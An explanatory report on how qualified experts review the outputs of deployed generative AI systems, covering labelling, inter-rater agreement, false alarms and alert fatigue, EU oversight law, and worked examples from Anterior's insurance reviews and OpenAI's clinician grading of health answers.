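# Human expert review of deployed generative AI systems: labelling good and bad answers and limiting reviewer overload

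## What expert review of a deployed system involves

Expert review of a deployed AI system means that qualified people, such as doctors, lawyers, benefits advisers and software engineers, check the system's outputs after an organisation has put it into use. This report covers generative systems, which produce text or code on request. Most of them run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to write more of it. Hospitals use these systems to draft replies to patients, insurers to compare a request for treatment with a policy's rules, and software companies to write code.

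Testing before launch does not establish whether a generative AI system works, because users bring cases the testers didn't think of. Suppliers also update the underlying model, and the medical guideline or benefit rule behind an answer may change. Wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as right ones, so a layperson often can't spot them. Organisations therefore have experts review answers after launch, but a model can write thousands of answers in the time a doctor needs to check a few dozen. The review budget is the number of outputs experts can review, or the hours they have for reviewing, in a given period. Much of designing a review process is deciding how to allocate it.

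### What the experts do

Experts have three jobs after launch: they label outputs, they approve or correct them, and they advise on the design of the system.

An expert label is a qualified person's recorded judgement that an output is good or bad, often with a reason ("wrong dose", "relies on a rule that lapsed last year"). A label is useful only if the organisation does something with it afterwards, such as counting errors, finding the kinds that recur, comparing a new version of the system with the old one, or training the model. Organisations also use labels to test an automated judge, which is a language model prompted to grade another model's outputs. To keep labels comparable, they write a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or an automated judge uses to grade an output. The question "Does the answer tell a patient with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance?" leaves doctors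 much less room to apply their own standards than "Is this a good answer?"

When experts approve or correct outputs, they check each one before it reaches the person it affects. For example, a nurse reads a drafted reply, changes a sentence and sends it. This protects the patient who receives the reply, which labelling alone does not do, but it takes time on every output. It also produces labels, because the organisation can compare the draft with the version that was sent. These labels need careful interpretation, since a heavy edit may reflect taste, and a draft sent unchanged may have been good or unread. Doctors who check AI-drafted messages to patients do let errors through.

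Experts advise on the system's design, including what it should attempt, which sources it should use, what the rubric should contain and how readily the software should interrupt people. They also advise on when the system should escalate a case, which means handing it to a human instead of deciding it. An hour of advice can save many hours of checking. Experts need saved labels to spot recurring errors. If a pharmacist notices from the labels that half of the bad answers concern one drug, the developers can make the system escalate every question about that drug, so that nobody has to catch those errors one at a time.

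### When review happens, and on which outputs

An organisation has to decide when experts review an output and which outputs they review. These decisions are separate, though people often treat them as one.

Experts can review an output before or after it takes effect. Review beforehand stops an error before it reaches anyone, but makes everyone wait for the reviewer. Retrospective review, done after the output takes effect, avoids this wait and lets reviewers work through a batch at a quiet hour, but a wrong prescription may already be at the pharmacy. It suits outputs that someone can still reverse. Before a launch or an upgrade, a system can also run in shadow mode, which logs its outputs without showing them to users. Experts then see real cases at no risk to anyone, although they don't learn how users would have reacted.

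Experts can read every output, a random sample, or only flagged outputs. A flag is a mark, set by software or a person, that sends an output to a reviewer. An alert is a flag shown to a person while they work, which may interrupt them. The traffic-light warnings at Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic chain, are alerts.

A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how often the system is wrong, because it does not depend on anyone's guess about where the errors are. However, it is a poor way to find rare errors. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a sample of 100 contains one bad output on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none. Software can flag the outputs that are more likely to be wrong, but reviewers who read only those never see the errors it did not flag. Many processes therefore need both methods. A clinic might hold every flagged prescription until a doctor approves it, and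 have a second doctor read a random hundred of the rest each month.

### When two experts disagree

Labels are only as useful as they are consistent, and the usual check is to give the same outputs to two reviewers who cannot see each other's answers. Inter-rater agreement is how often two reviewers give the same output the same label. Suppose that two doctors each label the same 100 answers:

| | Doctor B: good | Doctor B: bad | Total |
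|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctor A: good** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **Doctor A: bad** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 85 + 5 = 90 answers, or 90%. That sounds reassuring until one asks how often they would have agreed by luck. Each doctor calls 90% of the answers good. If their labels had nothing to do with each other, both would say "good" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of answers and both would say "bad" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance alone produces 82% agreement. Kappa is inter-rater agreement corrected for chance:

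kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so these two doctors are a bit less than halfway between the two. In the raw table, both doctors called only 5 answers bad, out of the 15 that at least one of them called bad. An engineer who worked only from Doctor A's list of failures would miss half of Doctor B's.

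The correction for chance agreement matters most when reviewers are overloaded. If Doctor B stops reading and marks all 100 answers good, she still agrees with Doctor A on 90 of them. But chance agreement is now also 90%, so kappa falls to 0, which is correct because her labels no longer separate good answers from bad ones.

Kappa depends on how common bad outputs are. With the same 90% agreement on a set where each doctor calls half of the answers bad, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.8. A kappa from a set of hand-picked hard cases therefore does not carry over to ordinary traffic. If kappa is low, one doctor may be careless, the rubric may be vague, or competent doctors may really differ on the question. Discussing the ten disputed answers usually reveals the cause, which can't be determined from kappa alone. A high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are right, since two reviewers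 can make the same mistake.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A false positive, or false alarm, is a flag on something acceptable. Precision is the share of flags that point to a real error. Even a rather good checker can have low precision when errors are rare, and this largely determines how much work almost any flag-based review process requires.

If a system produces 10,000 outputs a day and 1% are wrong, there are 100 wrong outputs and 9,900 good ones. Suppose a checker, such as a set of rules or an automated judge, flags 90% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the good ones. Reviewers then receive 585 flags, of which 90 are correct and 495 are false alarms. The second column below shows the same checker with a false-alarm rate of 1% instead of 5%.

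| | 5% false-alarm rate | 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 90 | 90 |
| False flags | 495 | 99 |
| All flags | 585 | 189 |
| Precision | 15% | 48% |
| Review time, at three minutes a flag | about 29 hours | about 9.5 hours |
| Review time for each error found | 19.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |

Twenty-nine hours is most of a working day for four people. Those reviewers would find five or six acceptable outputs for each bad one, even though the checker classifies 95% of outputs correctly. The checker is still useful, because reading all 10,000 outputs would take 500 hours, and a random sample of 585 would contain about six errors. But lowering the false-alarm rate would help far more than raising the catch rate. If the developers got the checker to catch all 100 errors but left the false-alarm rate at 5%, precision would rise only to 17%.

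Less obviously, improving the system makes the checker's flags less precise. Suppose the experts' labels help the developers halve the error rate, to 0.5%. The same checker now raises 45 true flags and about 498 false ones. Precision drops to about 8%, while the reviewers still spend 27 hours a day. To the reviewers, the flags seem worse, and a team that improves its model without retuning its checker will wear them out.

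The ten errors that the checker misses are among the 9,415 outputs it did not flag, roughly one in 940. A reviewer reading those outputs at random would need about 47 hours on average to find one, longer than it takes to review the whole day's flags. This is why organisations often know their checker's precision quite well, since every reviewed flag adds to the count, but have only a rough idea of how many errors it misses.

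These figures assume that reviewers judge every flag correctly, including the last one of the day. If reviewers who have dismissed 495 false alarms begin to dismiss half of the real errors too, the process stops 45 errors instead of 90 in the same 29 hours.

### Alert fatigue and automation bias

Alert fatigue is a lasting decline in people's appropriate responses to alerts after they have seen too many. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Both can affect the same review decision. A tired doctor who dismisses the warning on an AI-written draft and sends the draft gives too little weight to the software that raised the warning and too much to the software that wrote the draft.

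Medical software has for decades warned doctors about drug interactions, allergies or early signs of sepsis, and "alert fatigue" is a common explanation for why they override the warnings. Researchers have seldom defined the term. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) searched 22 systematic reviews of alerts to physicians for an operational definition, meaning explicit criteria for telling whether fatigue was present. Only one review had such a definition, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. The other 21 reported measures related to alerts without tying them to fatigue. Of the 22 reviews, twelve counted alerts, ten gave override rates, ten gave acceptance rates, and only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

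That last gap is the most serious. An override rate alone is weak evidence of how well a reviewer is working, because overriding a false alarm is the correct response. In the worked example, a reviewer who makes no mistakes dismisses 495 of 585 flags, an override rate of 85%, while a fatigued reviewer who dismisses everything has a rate of 100%. On a dashboard, the two rates could look like different degrees of the same problem.

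The term "false alarm rate" is ambiguous unless its denominator is given. The literature that Ray and colleagues covered reports false positives both as a share of all alerts and as a share of all cases that needed no alert. For the checker above, the first figure is 85% and the second is 5%. A vendor who quotes 5% and a nurse who complains that nearly all the alerts are wrong may therefore both be correct.

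Ray and colleagues recommend measuring alert fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses, relative to an earlier baseline and after allowing for other influences on how people respond. For instance, a busy winter on the wards could lower the rate for a month without any alert fatigue. They also discuss an earlier study in which doctors wrongly overrode drug-interaction alerts more often than other kinds, although those alerts did not have the highest override rate overall. General fatigue should raise override rates to a similar level across all kinds of alert. A problem with one kind suggests that doctors underrate that danger or that the alert is badly designed, in which case stating the severity more clearly may help more than reducing the number of alerts.

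The proposal is still untested, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge, and the reviews it is based on are mostly of middling quality. It is still a sensible target for anyone who runs a generative system, but it has two drawbacks. The organisation has to start measuring before its reviewers are tired, or it will have no baseline. Someone qualified also has to judge whether a sample of past responses was appropriate, which uses expert hours set aside for review.

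*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely in a national network in the United States. The tool flags suspected bleeding inside the skull on CT scans and is not a generative system. Only 12 of the 65 (18.5%) agreed that false alerts were rare enough to be acceptable. Twenty-two (33.8%) agreed that the extra time spent on false alerts outweighed the benefits, and 7 (10.8%) said that the tool had shortened their reading time. In their comments, the radiologists mostly attributed the false alerts to calcium deposits and image artefacts that the software mistook for blood. In seven comments, radiologists said that the result was sometimes late or missing when they came to read the scan.

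The base-rate problem probably accounts for some of this. Del Gaizo and colleagues point to earlier work on an "accuracy paradox", in which a detector with respectable test results seems inaccurate to its users because bleeds are uncommon and most alerts are therefore false. They surveyed users' opinions but did not count false alerts or time any readings, so their survey cannot show how low the precision was.

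Half of the radiologists (50.8%) trusted the tool when it agreed with their own reading, but only two of the 65 trusted it when it disagreed. If they behave as they answered, the tool will rarely change a reading, so it will rarely catch a bleed that a radiologist has missed. Still, 23 thought it lowered the risk of overlooking a subtle bleed on a busy shift, so they may take a second look at a scan it flags, even if they do not trust the flag. Automation bias seemed uncommon, as only four radiologists said they looked less carefully at a scan after the tool had found nothing. But few professionals would volunteer this about themselves, and Del Gaizo and colleagues warn against reading the figure as a measure of behaviour.

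### Human oversight in EU law

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, is due to make competent human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems a legal duty. These systems include sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and AI in products already regulated by other safety laws listed in Annex I. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text as of July 2026, providers must design such a system so that its overseers can understand its limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a share of errors that overseers must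 catch or a limit on how many alerts they may face. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal consequences of naming the bias in the statute. One difficulty is that the causes of the bias do not match how the Act divides duties between provider and deployer. The provider designs the screen and the deployer decides how many cases each person must clear in a day, and either can lead a reviewer to click "approve" by habit. These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026 published on EUR-Lex, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated by its research service in October 2026, gives the same dates. Systems already in use by then come under the duties only if their design changes significantly, except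 that those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14, but it allows the Commission to limit how far the article applies to Annex I products where sector law protects people at least as well.

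## Anterior: clinicians label insurance decisions and calibrate an automated judge

In the United States, a health insurer often has to agree to pay for a treatment before the patient can have it, a process called prior authorization. For example, when a doctor requests an MRI scan, nurses or doctors at the insurer check the patient's records against the insurer's rules. On a Stanford Medicine podcast, health-law professor Michelle Mello describes the process as difficult, slow and often painful for patients and the people who treat them.

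Anterior, a New York company, sells insurers Florence, a system that does this checking with a language model. Florence reads the medical record, answers the questions in the insurer's guideline, and either approves the request or escalates it to a clinician. It does not refuse treatment. An unnecessary escalation takes up a clinician's time and makes the patient wait, while a wrong approval can expose a patient to treatment they don't need, at the insurer's expense.

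Christopher Lovejoy, a doctor turned engineer, was Anterior's first technical employee and has explained its review process in several conference talks. In *How to Leverage Domain Expertise* (Lovejoy, 2026), he recalls that he first checked the outputs himself and, when a decision was wrong, rewrote the code or the prompt (the model's written instructions). He could not keep up alone as the number of customers grew, so he built a review screen and hired clinicians to use it.

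### The review screen

Anterior calls the screen Scalpel. The medical record and the guideline are on the right, where the clinician can see them without scrolling. The question and the AI's answer are on the left. ZenML's *Building Custom AI Review Dashboards for Production LLM Monitoring* (2025), a software vendor's summary of Anterior's own account, gives the order in which a clinician works:

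1. Read a summary of the case.
2. Read the question that the AI had to answer.
3. Look at the relevant evidence in the medical record.
4. Read the AI's answer and judge it.

Clinicians had their own ways of doing this work, and Anterior chose one sequence for all of them. Reviewers who see the evidence first can form a view before reading the AI's answer. This should reduce automation bias, though neither Lovejoy nor ZenML reports a test of this.

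Most of the other features came from watching people work. Nurses kept opening new tabs to look up medical terms, so Anterior put a reference sidebar on the screen. It also added keyboard shortcuts and a progress indicator, and it hid each decision until the reviewer needed to make it.

Hamel Husain, a consultant who helps companies test their AI products, gives similar advice in hamel.dev's *What makes a good custom interface for reviewing LLM outputs?* (2025). A drafted email should look like an email, and less important details should stay hidden until the reviewer wants them. He also suggests showing an automated judge's verdict next to the output. This helps with sorting cases, but it is risky when the expert's label will later be used to test the judge, because a reviewer who has seen the verdict may go along with it. hamel.dev's *AI Evals* is a guide based on a course Husain teaches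 with the researcher Shreya Shankar. To avoid a similar problem, it has reviewers annotate at least 30 outputs by themselves before an AI assistant suggests any faults, since early suggestions can bias them.

A finished AI-written report can be hard to review because the doctor has to trace each claim back to the patient's history. Husain and Shankar suggest showing the doctor the extracted facts first, with links to the source, and generating the report only after the doctor has corrected them. Scalpel's reviewers get some of the same benefit because they judge the answer to one guideline question at a time.

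### From a wrong answer to a fix

Lovejoy (2025), in *Mission-Critical Evals at Scale*, describes a request for an MRI scan of the neck. One guideline question asked whether the patient had had an earlier brain MRI "suspicious for" multiple sclerosis. Florence found a brain scan with abnormal areas typical of the disease and answered that this confirmed suspicious findings. The scan was real and Florence described it correctly, but the patient already had a diagnosis of multiple sclerosis. Lovejoy explains that a doctor who calls a finding suspicious implies that nobody has confirmed the disease yet, so the correct answer was no.

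The clinician labels such an answer "incorrect" and writes a critique, a short statement of what is wrong with it. The system combines the critique with the original answer to produce a reference answer, which states what the right response would have been. Here, the reference answer contains the guideline question, the value "false", and an explanation that the scan reflects a known diagnosis. "False" applies only to that question and does not mean that the patient should be refused the neck scan. Engineers can now run each new version of Florence on the same case and compare the result with the reference answer.

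The clinician also records how the AI failed. *Make your LLM app a Domain Expert* (Lovejoy, 2025) lists three broad types: extracting facts from the record, clinical reasoning, and interpreting the rules. Each has subtypes, and according to ZenML, reviewers can propose new ones in a text box. Anterior then counts how many wrong approvals each type causes, because its customers care most about those. A product manager with clinical training picks the type to work on first and gives an engineer a set of recent cases that failed in that way, perhaps a hundred from the past week. The engineer changes the prompt or the model until the score on that set reaches a target, and the manager checks whether the change has made other results worse before releasing it.

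These sets contain only cases the old version failed, so its score on them starts near zero. That exaggerates progress somewhat, because a language model can answer the same question differently on a second run, and the old version might pass some of the cases if the engineer ran it again. Rerunning it gives a fairer starting point.

Some fixes don't need an engineer, because clinicians can use a button in Scalpel to add medical knowledge while they review a case. In the MRI case, a clinician could add a note on what "suspicious" means in that guideline. The team tests such notes on the relevant failures and on a wider set of cases, and Lovejoy says they can go live the same day. He shows the corrected MRI answer in his talk but doesn't say which change produced it, so a note is only a likely explanation.

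Another of Lovejoy's examples shows why the wider test matters. The model said there was no suspicion of a condition because the patient already had it, which Lovejoy treats as a mistake. This is the reverse of the MRI case, so a general rule that "suspicious" excludes a confirmed diagnosis would fix the MRI case but cause this error. The note therefore has to apply to a particular guideline. Insurers also read the same words differently. If a guideline requires "unsuccessful" treatment for six weeks, one insurer may count a patient whose knee pain has partly improved and another may not. Lovejoy began to automate the improvements because Anterior's engineers could not keep up with these differences by hand.

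### How the automated judge picks cases

Lovejoy uses invented round numbers to show why clinicians can't review a fixed share of decisions as volume grows. If each clinician reviews 100 decisions a day, five clinicians can check half of 1,000 daily decisions. At 10,000 decisions a day, checking half takes 50 clinicians, which was more people than Anterior employed. Cutting the share to 5% brings the number back to five, but at 100,000 decisions a day the company needs 50 again. Even those 50 would see a particular mistake that occurs once in 10,000 decisions only about once every two days.

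Anterior automatically grades every decision before any clinician sees it. No reference answer exists at that point, so the automated judge estimates how likely Florence's decision is to be correct. Its grades range from high confidence that the decision is correct to very low confidence, which indicates a likely error. The judge can use a language model, logical checks, or both.

A threshold turns the grade into a prediction of what the decision should have been. Comparing these predictions with Florence's decisions gives a running estimate of the error rate, including on cases that no clinician reads. To decide which cases clinicians see first, Anterior combines the grade with the cost of the procedure, the risk of bias and past error rates on similar cases, and prioritizes those that seem most important and most likely to be wrong. Once Anterior trusted the judge enough, it also began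 using it to check Florence's decisions before they reached the customer. Decisions with a high grade go straight to the customer. The others go to a more expensive model, an on-call clinician at Anterior, or the insurer's own reviewers.

The clinicians' labels show how often the judge is right, and Anterior uses them to improve it. But the judge also chooses many of the cases that clinicians label, so they are least likely to see the mistakes it makes with confidence. A judge could easily have given the MRI answer a high grade, because it cited the right scan and read well. Lovejoy does not say whether Anterior's clinicians also read a random sample of high-confidence decisions, which would show how many such errors get through.

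### Which of Anterior's figures are measurements

Lovejoy mixes results with numbers he made up as illustrations, and the written version of his talk separates some of the made-up numbers from the results. All of the measurements are Anterior's own.

| Figure | Status | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million people | Company's figure | Counts members of the insurers it serves, not patients whose requests Florence assessed |
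| Over 100,000 decisions reviewed | Company's figure, from ZenML's summary | Lovejoy speaks of "tens of thousands"; neither gives a period |
| Fewer than ten clinical experts | Company's figure | No hours or cost per review |
| 94% agreement between automated and human reviews | Company's figure | No sample size or method of calculation |
| F1 score up from 95.73% to 99.24% | Company's figure | One customer, eight weeks, no sample size |
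| 1,000 to 100,000 decisions a day | Illustration | Not Anterior's actual volume |
| One error in 1,000 or 10,000 cases | Illustration | Not Florence's error rate |
| 100 reviews per clinician per day | Illustration | Not a measured speed |

The two counts of reviewed decisions differ, but both are plausible. Nine clinicians each reviewing 100 decisions a day would need about 111 working days to read 100,000. AI Engineer's *Healthcare AI and clinical workflow automation*, a profile of the company, repeats the figure of 50 million for 2026 and names Geisinger Health Plan among the organisations using the company's system.

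The 94% agreement compares well with the 95% that Anterior reports between its human reviewers. But if Anterior's figures are raw percentages and both reviewers call 90% of decisions correct, 94% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only 0.67.

The F1 score combines the share of approvals that were right with the share of approvable requests that the system approved. In its slides, Anterior (2025) reports these as 100% and 98.44% for a health plan with 550,000 members, and says that review time fell by 74%. (Those two values give an F1 score of 99.21%, slightly below the 99.24% on the slides.) A perfect record on approvals means little without the number of approvals checked. If clinicians checked 300 and found no errors, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be about 1%. There is also no comparison group to show how much of the eight-week gain came from the clinicians' labels.

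### Critique shadowing

Anterior built its process around its own product. Husain's method, "critique shadowing", is a general recipe for turning one expert's judgement into an automated judge. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, recommended it that October. The full instructions are in hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*:

1. Find the principal domain expert, the person whose judgement matters most to the product. For a tool that analyses contracts, this would be a lawyer.
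2. Collect varied examples of what users ask, from real use or, if there is little of that, from requests written by a language model. Run them through the system and save the answers.
3. Have the expert mark each answer pass or fail and write a critique. Husain starts with about 30 examples and continues until no new kinds of failure appear.
4. Fix the obvious errors before building a judge, and have the expert look again.
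5. Write a prompt for the judge that includes some of the expert's critiques as examples. Compare its verdicts with the expert's, revise the prompt, and repeat until they agree well enough.
6. Run the judge on more cases, work out where failures are concentrated, and sort them by cause.
7. Build narrower judges for the problems that remain.

Husain followed this process at Honeycomb, a company whose software helps engineers monitor their systems. Its assistant turned plain English into database queries. When a user asked for the slowest trace (the record of one request passing through a system), the assistant wrote a query for the longest duration but did not group the results by trace. The user would have seen a duration without learning which trace it belonged to. The judge's prompt included this query, labelled "bad", with a critique explaining the error. Husain sent the judge's verdicts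 in a spreadsheet to Phillip Carter, Honeycomb's expert. Carter added his own verdicts and critiques, and Husain used the differences to revise the prompt. After three rounds, the judge and Carter agreed more than 90% of the time. About half of the examples were failures, so much less of this agreement is due to chance than if the same figure had come from ordinary traffic.

Husain insists on pass or fail because reviewers rarely agree on what separates a 3 from a 4, and an engineer doesn't know what to do with either score. People also choose the middle of a scale to avoid a hard decision. But a pass can hide a serious weakness. In one of Husain's examples, an assistant cancels a flight without asking the user to confirm. The answer passes because the user asked for the cancellation, and only the critique records the missing confirmation. In medicine, it may be better to grade the safety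 step as a separate pass-or-fail question. The current hamel.dev guide recommends splitting questions this way when a team wants to track gradual progress.

The guide is also stricter about testing the judge. It recommends a separate judge for each type of failure, with 100 to 200 expert labels for each. Between 10% and 20% of the labelled examples can go into the prompt. The team uses about half of the rest to revise the judge and keeps the other half for one final test, because a judge revised many times on the same examples may do well on those and poorly on new ones. Instead of a single agreement figure, Husain and Shankar want the share of bad outputs that the judge catches and the share of good outputs that it passes. A judge that fails too many good outputs sends experts false alarms. At three minutes a label, 200 labels take an expert ten hours, so the guide reserves such judges for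 failures that persist after simple fixes and that ordinary code can't detect.

### One expert or several

In hamel.dev's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025), Husain recommends that most small and medium-sized companies let one expert, a "benevolent dictator", decide what counts as good after others have had the chance to give their opinions. His main reasons are that the labels then don't contradict each other and arguments don't hold up the work. Lovejoy reaches the same view from experience. He describes a company with two senior clinicians, neither of whom clearly had the final say. Work on quality was slow, and both left after 12 to 18 months, taking their knowledge of the product with them. He suspects that a lack of ownership was part of the reason.

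A single expert may not know enough, however. Tandem, a company whose software writes notes of medical consultations, started with one doctor who reviewed notes and rewrote prompts. As it expanded to more countries and specialties, it put other doctors in charge of their own areas, without asking several doctors to vote on each note.

The stronger reason to involve a second expert is that no one can detect a lone expert's mistakes from that expert's labels alone. If a doctor wrongly believes that a certain dose is safe, a judge calibrated to the doctor's labels will repeat the error, and the two will agree closely. Having a second expert independently label a small share of outputs would reveal many of these errors with little extra work. When the experts disagree, Husain and Shankar advise them to find the part of the rubric that caused the disagreement, rewrite it, and relabel the affected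 outputs. If they still disagree, one expert makes the final decision and records the reason, which keeps a single standard while letting others challenge it.

### Criteria drift

Even one expert's standard changes as they grade, which Shankar (2024) named "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* The paper presents EvalGen, a tool that proposes grading criteria, writes automated checks for them, asks people to grade some outputs, and keeps the checks that best match their grades. People needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helped them work out their criteria. Some criteria depended on the particular outputs they had seen, so people could not have written down every criterion in advance.

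Carter had a similar experience at Honeycomb, where reading the judge's explanations made him realise he had been inconsistent on some unusual cases. Practical advice has since changed to account for this. In the current hamel.dev guide, Husain and Shankar tell teams to read outputs and take open-ended notes before writing a detailed rubric, because reviewers with a checklist may overlook problems that are not on it. They also advise repeating the exercise, typically every two to four weeks, with at least 100 new outputs.

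Drift makes it hard to compare results over time. If the failure rate rises from 6% to 9% over a month, the system may have got worse or the expert may have become stricter. The team can check by mixing some of last month's outputs, without their old labels, into this month's batch. If the expert now fails more of them, the expert has become stricter, and the team should relabel the older examples and revise the judge to match.

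### Correcting a judge's count with expert labels

A judge that disagrees with the expert can still help to measure the error rate, as long as the expert labels a random sample. Suppose that a judge grades 10,000 outputs and fails 8% of them. An expert then labels 200 chosen at random, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge fails 7% of those 200 and the expert fails 10%, so the judge's rate is three percentage points too low on the sample. Adding the difference to its overall rate gives the corrected estimate:

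corrected rate = judge's rate on all outputs + (expert's rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample) = 8% + (10% − 7%) = 11%

This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, which combines many model predictions with a few trusted labels. The expert's sample alone would give an estimate of 10%. But the judge failed a smaller share of outputs in the sample than it did overall (7% against 8%), which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too few bad outputs, so the method raises the estimate.

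The error margin depends mostly on how often the judge and the expert disagree on individual outputs. Their 200 verdicts might look like this:

| | Expert: fail | Expert: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: fail** | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| **Judge: pass** | 8 | 178 | 186 |
| **Total** | 20 | 180 | 200 |

They disagree on ten outputs, or 5%. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one random sample to another, is:

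standard error = √((share of disagreements − difference²) / sample size) = √((0.05 − 0.03²) / 200) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

The 95% error margin is about twice that, or 3.1 points, so the true rate probably lies between 8% and 14%. With the expert's labels alone, the margin would be 4.2 points. Reducing it to 3.1 points without the judge would take nearly 370 labels, so using the judge saves the expert about 170 labels.

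A poor judge can make the estimate less precise than the expert's labels alone. Suppose the totals stay the same, but the judge and the expert fail only two of the same outputs. They then disagree on 30, and although the estimate is still 11%, its margin grows to 5.4 points. With these totals, the expert's 10% is more precise once they disagree on more than 18 of the 200. A weighted version of the method avoids this problem by relying less on the judge when its verdicts correlate weakly with the expert's. Having the judge grade another 10,000 outputs would hardly narrow the margin, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

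The correction estimates that about 1,100 outputs are bad but doesn't identify them. The judge failed only 800, some of them wrongly. The correction also doesn't work if the 200 outputs come from the front of a queue like Anterior's, which starts with the cases in which the judge has low confidence. The 200 also can't include examples the team used to revise the judge's prompt, because the judge would disagree with the expert less often on those than on the other 9,800.

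## OpenAI: doctors and therapists grade ChatGPT's health answers

Anterior can hold a doubtful decision until a clinician has reviewed it. OpenAI can't do that with ChatGPT because more than 230 million people ask it health questions every week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), and they read each answer as soon as the model has written it. OpenAI instead collects expert judgement in advance. Doctors and therapists help define a good answer, grade samples and test new versions. Their labels can improve later answers but can't help anyone who has already acted on a bad one.

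### Answers to people in distress

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better in conversations that show signs of psychosis or mania, concern suicide or self-harm, or involve a user who seems to rely on the chatbot at the expense of relationships with other people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care practitioners worked on this project, drawn from a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. They wrote ideal responses, analysed or rated the model's answers, or gave general advice. Some may have done only one of these, so fewer than 170 may have graded answers.

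OpenAI wrote detailed guides, called taxonomies, to define desired and undesired answers, and had outside mental-health experts review the definitions. In one of its examples, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The improved answer takes the fear seriously, states that no aircraft can do this, offers calming exercises, and suggests contacting a friend, a professional or a crisis line. An answer that went along with the belief would count as undesired. OpenAI used the taxonomies to train the model and to track its performance, so a mistake in a taxonomy could make the answers worse while the scores went up.

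Psychiatrists and psychologists then graded more than 1,800 answers from the new and earlier models. The table shows their results alongside OpenAI's two other measurements.

| Type of conversation | Clinicians: fall in undesired answers, compared with GPT-4o | Automated grading: acceptable answers, August version → October version | OpenAI's estimate for real traffic: fall in undesired answers |
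|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% (677 answers) | 27% → 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% (630 answers) | 77% → 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% (507 answers) | 50% → 97% | about 80% |

The automated grades rose much more than the clinicians' grades, but the two columns use different baselines. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, while the automated graders compared it with the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI also reports the clinicians' results only as relative reductions in undesired answers, so a 39% reduction could mean a drop from 50% to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%.

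The choice of test cases exaggerates the automated gains. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. This lowers the old version's score, as with Anterior's sets of past failures. The addendum also reports that the rate of made-up answers on a separate test of short factual questions rose slightly, from 49% to 52%.

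The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of the answers. That is a kappa of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 if they rated half the answers undesirable, and lower if they rated fewer undesirable. Because two clinicians disagreed on roughly one answer in four, an automated score of 92% doesn't mean that a particular psychiatrist would accept 92% of the answers.

OpenAI chose difficult cases partly because relevant conversations are rare. It estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a clinician who read 10,000 random messages would expect to find one. Software can search for such messages, but OpenAI acknowledges that when cases are this rare, even an accurate detector may raise more false alarms than correct flags. The estimates for real traffic depend on such software, and OpenAI warns that small changes in measurement can shift them considerably.

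### From a doctor's judgement to a score

HealthBench, a test that Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in May 2025, uses rubrics so that clinicians' judgements can be applied to new models' answers, whereas a grade applies to only one answer. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports that 262 physicians helped to build it and that each of its 5,000 conversations has its own rubric. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the rubrics contain 48,000 criteria, or about ten per conversation.

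A physician gives each criterion between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not do. The model under test writes the next reply in the conversation. A second model, GPT-4.1, then decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and the score is:

score = points for all criteria met, including negative ones / total of the positive points available

Suppose a user writes that they have been wheezing since last night and that four uses of their inhaler have only partly helped. The reply explains that this is a warning sign, lists some danger signs to watch for, and advises seeing a doctor tomorrow. This invented rubric shows how the scoring works:

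| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to get emergency care now | +10 | No | 0 |
| Lists danger signs, such as trouble speaking | +6 | Yes | +6 |
| Explains why poor relief from the inhaler matters | +5 | Yes | +5 |
| Uses language a patient can follow | +3 | Yes | +3 |
| Suggests waiting until the next day | −8 | Yes | −8 |
| **Total** | **24 available** | | **6** |

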